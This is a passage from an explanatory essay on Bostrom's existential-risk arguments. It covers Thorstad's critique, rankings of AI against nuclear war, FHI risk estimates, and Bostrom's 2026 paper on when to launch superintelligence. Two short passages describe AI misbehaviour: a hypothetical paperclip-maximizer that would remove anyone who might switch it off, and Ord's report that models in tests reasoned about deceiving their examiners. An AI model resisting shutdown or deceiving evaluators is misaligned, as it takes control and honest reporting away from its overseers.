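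One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the study is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw could be in the background theory, the model of the particular problem, or the calculation. Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

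This correction matters a lot for particle accelerators and asteroids, where the estimates are tiny, but hardly at all for an estimate like the conference's 5% for AI. Doubt could raise or lower a 5% estimate. But anyone who claims to have shown that the risk from AI is one in a billion has to allow for a mistake in the argument, and that allowance would probably be much larger than the estimate.

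### Size and priority

Bostrom's argument ranks existential risks above other harms but does not rank them against each other. The same 10¹⁶ lives are at stake whether AI, a pathogen or a nuclear war destroys the whole future, so the priority among these risks depends only on how far a given amount of effort would lower the probability of each.

The conference's median estimates of extinction risk this century, though shaky, illustrate this. They were 5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war. If the same effort would cut either risk by a tenth, working on AI would remove 0.5 percentage points and working on nuclear war would remove 0.1, so AI would come first. But if that effort would cut the nuclear risk by 60% and the AI risk by only a tenth, nuclear war would come first despite being the smaller risk, because working on it would remove 0.6 points. With these medians, nuclear war takes priority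 whenever the percentage cut in its risk would be more than five times the percentage cut in AI risk for the same effort.

Bostrom had no such estimates of tractability, but he discusses what affects it. Any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids alone, whereas avoiding an arms race or giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part. In the FAQ, he suggests a staffed underground refuge with supplies for a decade or more, which could help a small population outlast plagues, nuclear winters and the collapse of food production. The refuge would presumably help much less against a hostile superintelligence. He thinks the most cost-effective step may be research into the risks and possible countermeasures, because so little is known about either.

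Bostrom also expected that if more research money became available, too much of it would go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of superintelligence, nanotechnology, totalitarianism and synthetic biology. This concern supports giving neglected risks more attention, but it doesn't justify putting AI ahead of the others on his list.

### Thorstad's objection

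The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

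At a risk of 20% per century, this is only 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of value. If we cut the risk in this century alone by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the benefit under Thorstad's formula is a tenth of *v*. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.8% is worth the same, because the future we might save is ten times as valuable but we are a tenth as likely to save it. In this model, a higher risk doesn't make a proportional cut any more valuable, and it makes a cut of one percentage point less valuable, although high estimates of existential risk are often taken as a reason to work on it.

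In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies this to Bostrom's figures. With a 20% risk in each century, the 10¹⁶ future lives shrink to an expected 4 billion. Lowering this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth about 50 lives instead of Bostrom's 100 million. Bostrom's multiplication is correct only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years, and people today have little control over most of that risk. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the billion years requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay at a billion or more. He cites a projection that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

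The best reply Thorstad offers to the objection is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *High risk, low reward*, he calculates that if risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160*v*. If the later risk is 1% per century, the same cut is worth only 1.6*v*. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth about 0.1*v* in either case, because we would be very unlikely to reach safety whatever we did now.

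So the value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on the reasons for expecting the danger to end. Thorstad finds the usual reasons inadequate. He considers the appeal to growing wisdom too vague, and he argues that settling other planets protects against asteroids much better than against engineered diseases or hostile AI. He leaves open the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage the risks. Bostrom expects something similar. He thinks the risk might be extremely low after technological maturity, partly because few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered and partly because a mature civilization would have superintelligence to foresee and prevent disasters.

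Other replies rely on uncertainty. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that the expected value stays small only if there is almost no chance of bringing the risk close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 1% chance of lasting Bostrom's full billion years if it survives this century. The expected future is then at least 10¹⁴ lives, and his tiny reduction in risk is worth a million. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. These replies seem strong against the simple model, which assumes that *r* never changes. But they don't restore Bostrom's original 100 million lives, and the result still depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

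Thorstad's objection makes existential risk reduction look less valuable compared with, say, preventing malaria. It doesn't alone change whether AI or nuclear war should take priority, because it lowers the estimated value of the future that either could destroy. But if only a safe superintelligence can end the time of perils, much of the value of preventing a nuclear war also depends on AI going well afterwards.

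### Tiny probabilities and non-drastic changes

Some critics accept that the future could be vast but object to multiplying its value by a tiny probability. By that rule, a donor should let 100 million people die for a one-in-100-million chance of saving slightly more than 10¹⁶. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that infinite values and extremely small probabilities raise unresolved problems. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* proposes a decision theory that gives extra weight to worse outcomes instead of maximizing expected value. Another option is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be, but *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that what we ought to do today could then depend on how well life went in ancient societies or alien civilizations.

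This objection is weaker if the risk is large. A 5% chance of extinction from AI is not tiny, and neither is a reduction of half a percentage point in that chance. The objection is stronger when applied to one person's donation or career, which may have only a minute chance of affecting the outcome.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also challenges maxipok directly. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If the best future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Under maxipok, one should still accept it, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as existential. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

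The example is relevant to AI because advanced AI could enforce a constitution or a division of power indefinitely. Who controls such systems, and what legal rights digital minds receive, could then matter for as long as civilization lasts, even if no existential catastrophe occurs. A ranking by existential risk alone would leave out this reason to work on AI.

### Whose lives count

Almost all of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's calculation are those of people who do not exist yet. Many philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death, and anyone who agrees with them can reject the calculation. If only the roughly eight billion people alive now are counted, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 80 lives.

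Bostrom replies that many other moral outlooks also support preventing existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams bases ethics partly on loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project, which a catastrophe would end or drastically curtail. Such a catastrophe would also frustrate many people's strong preferences, and we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Bostrom concedes that these views may give existential risk less priority than his calculation does. In the FAQ, he says that perhaps we should both help people who need it now and reduce existential risk, since there is no consensus on the underlying moral questions.

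Counting only people alive today also changes the comparison between AI and nuclear war, because a war that kills billions is then a large part of the worst possible loss, even if humanity recovers. Using the conference's median estimates, a 5% chance of extinction by AI amounts to about 400 million expected deaths in today's population. For nuclear war, a 1% chance of extinction and a further 9% chance of at least a billion deaths amount to at least 170 million. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk falls from five to one to little more than two to one. Nuclear war becomes the greater risk if the nuclear wars that humanity survives would kill more than about 3.6 billion people on average.

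## 2014 to 2026: later FHI estimates and Bostrom's current view

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is about AI alone. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an interview about the book, Miles reports that Bostrom now thought superintelligence might be the most dangerous of all the threats he had studied. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes the book's thesis as being that AI might be a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Many AI researchers disagreed, including a leading one who said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

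Bostrom's central worry was still that nobody knew how to give a machine a safe goal. Miles asked whether it would help to limit the paperclip-maker from his 2003 paper to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom answered that the machine would then try to maximize the probability of having made exactly the right number. It would still have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off, and it could keep recounting the paperclips with ever larger instruments. This assumes that the machine would pursue even the tiniest gain in probability, and a system that stopped once it was sure enough would not behave this way.

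He also thought the problem was badly neglected, with "maybe six people" working on it full time. A few more researchers could make a large difference to so small a field, so even someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely has a reason to work on AI.

His advice on timing had also changed. In 2002 he had wanted superintelligence developed early, as protection against nanotechnology. He now told Miles that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone it until it was safe, and then perhaps wait another generation or two to check for mistakes. But he did not think humanity could pause.

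### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, the longer humanity goes without a defence against asteroids, the more likely it is that one will hit. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and humanity faces it once. Delaying the transition can raise or lower the step risk, depending on what people do with the time.

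This makes it hard to compare the risks of AI and nuclear war century by century. Suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing extinction in every century that the weapons exist, and the arrival of superintelligence has a 5% chance of doing so, once. These are the medians from the 2008 conference, applied to a longer period. Over one century, AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But the nuclear risk over *n* centuries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 5% in the sixth century and reaches 9.6% after ten.

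An estimate of the risk from AI "this century" also depends on both how likely superintelligence is to arrive by 2100 and how dangerous its arrival would be. If it were certain to arrive after 2100, its risk for this century would be zero, but the danger would only be postponed. The risk of nuclear war already exists, so a century without one would mean that humanity had survived that century's risk rather than postponed it.

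The distinction isn't exact, because the danger of nuclear war rises and falls with international tension, and AI could create a lasting state risk. Bostrom described to Miles a world with many competing AIs, where digital minds copy themselves so fast that wages fall below what a human needs to live on.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI, which build up the longer that period lasts, to be low compared with the step risk of the transition to AI. This was a large part of his reason for thinking that fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. The guide also notes an exception for anyone who counts only the interests of people alive today, who may die before superintelligence arrives and so have a reason to hurry. Bostrom wrote a paper on this exception twelve years later.

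### Rankings by other FHI researchers

In 2014, Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2008 survey with Bostrom, published *The five biggest threats to human existence*, a list for general readers. The five were nuclear war, a bioengineered pandemic, superintelligence, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". He gave no probabilities and warned that the list was not final. He left out climate change because it was unlikely to make the whole planet uninhabitable.

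Two other publications gave numerical estimates. In *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation and Stuart Armstrong of FHI compared twelve risks and estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or civilization collapses and never recovers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the FHI philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The table converts Ord's odds to percentages.

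| Hazard | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 10% (1 in 10) |
| Engineered pandemics (for Pamlin and Armstrong, synthetic biology) | 0.01% | 3% (1 in 30) |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Climate change | 0.01% (over 200 years) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.00003% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.00013% | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) |
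| All existential risks | – | 17% (1 in 6) |

Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk, as do Pamlin and Armstrong at the top of their range. But by starting that range at zero, they came close to admitting that they did not know. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs for synthetic biology, and his figure for nuclear war is 20 times theirs. Their estimates for asteroids, which astronomers can count, are nearly the same.

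Ord could base his estimate of natural risks on the fossil record. He explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a species typically survives for about 10,000 centuries, so the natural risk of extinction can't be much more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. There is no similar record for AI, so Ord started from the view, which he attributed to AI experts as a group, that there was about a 1 in 2 chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. That 1 in 5 is mostly his own judgement of how hard it will be to give these systems human values.

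Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, but it would not put nuclear war above AI, because those two estimates differ by a factor of 100. His estimates also allow for the efforts he expected people to make against each risk, so a dangerous hazard can have a low estimate because he expected a good response.

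*The Precipice* describes the case for existential risk from AI as the most speculative of the major risks it covers. Asked about this in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord said the case was "certainly less speculative now". He cited the public statement by leaders of top AI companies that the risk of extinction from AI should be taken as seriously as nuclear war. He was also worried by a change in how language models are trained. Early models mainly imitated human text and had no real aims, but developers now also train models by rewarding success at tasks, and in some tests the models have reasoned about how to deceive their examiners. But he added that experts still disagree much more about the danger from AI than about supervolcanoes.

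### Bostrom's comparison with climate change

In an interview for Business Insider's *AI is a greater threat to human existence than climate change* (2019), Bostrom said that "AI is a bigger threat to human existence than climate change" and that he did not expect climate change to be the biggest change of the century. He explained that AI could turn out very well or very badly, and that if it went badly, the result would be far worse than climate change. This is mainly a claim about how bad the worst outcome would be, and he gave no probability for either hazard. His 2002 list also ranked AI above climate change.

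Bostrom called FHI's April 2024 closure "death by bureaucracy", as Al-Sibai (2025) recounts in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*.

### The 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He rejects the comparison between developing it and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so eventually. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could find cures for disease and ageing.

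His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year in rich countries, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

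(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to about 67%.

The 97% is the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is to do without superintelligence forever, not Bostrom's estimate of the actual danger. In practice, people could also wait.

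### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research gradually lowers the risk of a launch. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the average person has 40 years left, about 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die each year. The best moment to launch follows from comparing the two effects. Let *P* be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone. Another year's delay is worthwhile if

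fall in *P* over the year > 2.5% × (1 − *P*) − 0.07%.

The first term on the right is the share of people who would die that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them. The small correction accounts for the people who would still die each year after a successful launch. To justify the delay, a year of safety work has to remove about 1.2 percentage points of risk when *P* is 50%, and about 2.2 when *P* is 10%.

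The next table applies this rule to a starting risk of 50%. The figures are worked out here from Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan and are not his own.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own results. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes. In most of his cases it is less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

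He then adds complications that shift the best launch date. If people care less about years in the distant future, the 1,400-year lifespan loses much of its value and the best date moves later. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, the same impatience can move the date earlier, because people want the better life sooner. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours an earlier launch.

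Under many assumptions, Bostrom concludes, the best course is to move quickly to AGI (roughly, AI with general human-level ability) and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late pause makes sense if researchers learn more about safety from studying the actual system than from theoretical work beforehand. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

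### What the model leaves out

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom's 2013 argument for reducing existential risk rests on the impersonal view, which the paper leaves to future work. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

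On the impersonal view, humanity's survival matters most, so the drawback of waiting is the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe rather than the yearly death rate. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% each year, as the Stern Review assumes, and the AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch is about 1%. Bostrom notes that he argued in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be best on this view if they lowered existential risk.

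On the person-affecting view, ageing and disease are also the main reason to hurry AI development, and the other existential risks hardly affect the result. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes. A 1% chance per century of extinction by nuclear war would add only about 0.01 percentage points to that. The 2008 volume's editors had made a similar point about ageing.

### Objections and replies

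The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He points out that under some assumptions an immediate launch is optimal in the model even when the chance of disaster is 95%. He objects first that the model leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only those who already exist, and he argues that its effects largely cancel out. People want their children to be safe, which favours waiting, but they want their ageing parents to live, which favours speed.

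Häggström also argues that most people would never accept a large risk of universal death in exchange for a chance of living a thousand years. If so, a calculation based on their expected years of good life doesn't represent what they want. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose such a gamble on people on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests. He thinks the builders of superintelligence should first have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

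These objections show that the calculation answers a narrower question than what humanity should do, but they do not show an error in it. In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom largely agreed. He said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one possible part of a more complex morality and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

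Häggström had anticipated this defence and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Other critics complained that the bold lines, such as the comparison with surgery, are stated without conditions. Bostrom answered that his earlier papers also followed a single view, the impersonal one, which is even further from how governments decide. His point about method is fair, and he states the person-affecting stance in the abstract. But he also presents the choice in the introduction as one for "humanity as a whole", so readers may take the results as general advice.

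Some critics objected that the model counts failure as death, when a superintelligence controlled by a cruel elite could keep people alive in misery. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the successful years are good, the 97% limit would fall to about 49%. Others asked why medicine couldn't extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late.

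### His most recent statements

According to Al-Sibai, Bostrom told *The London Standard* in 2025 that the world seemed to be on track towards AGI and that he was impressed by the speed of progress over the past several years. "It's all happening now," he said. His view of the other risks also seems to have shifted. In 2014 he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the danger from AI, but in the 2026 paper he writes that, without superintelligence, existential risk "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies appear. That increase would make a long delay less attractive on the impersonal view as well.

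By September 2026 the head of a leading AI company, Anthropic's Amodei, was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Bostrom's 2026 paper implies that slowing down is worthwhile only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

Bostrom's 2026 paper does not rank AI against nuclear war or engineered pandemics. He varies the probability of an AI catastrophe in the model rather than forecasting it, using values that range from low to what he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme. His 2019 remark is more definite about how AI ranks against climate change, but it covers no other hazard and gives no number.
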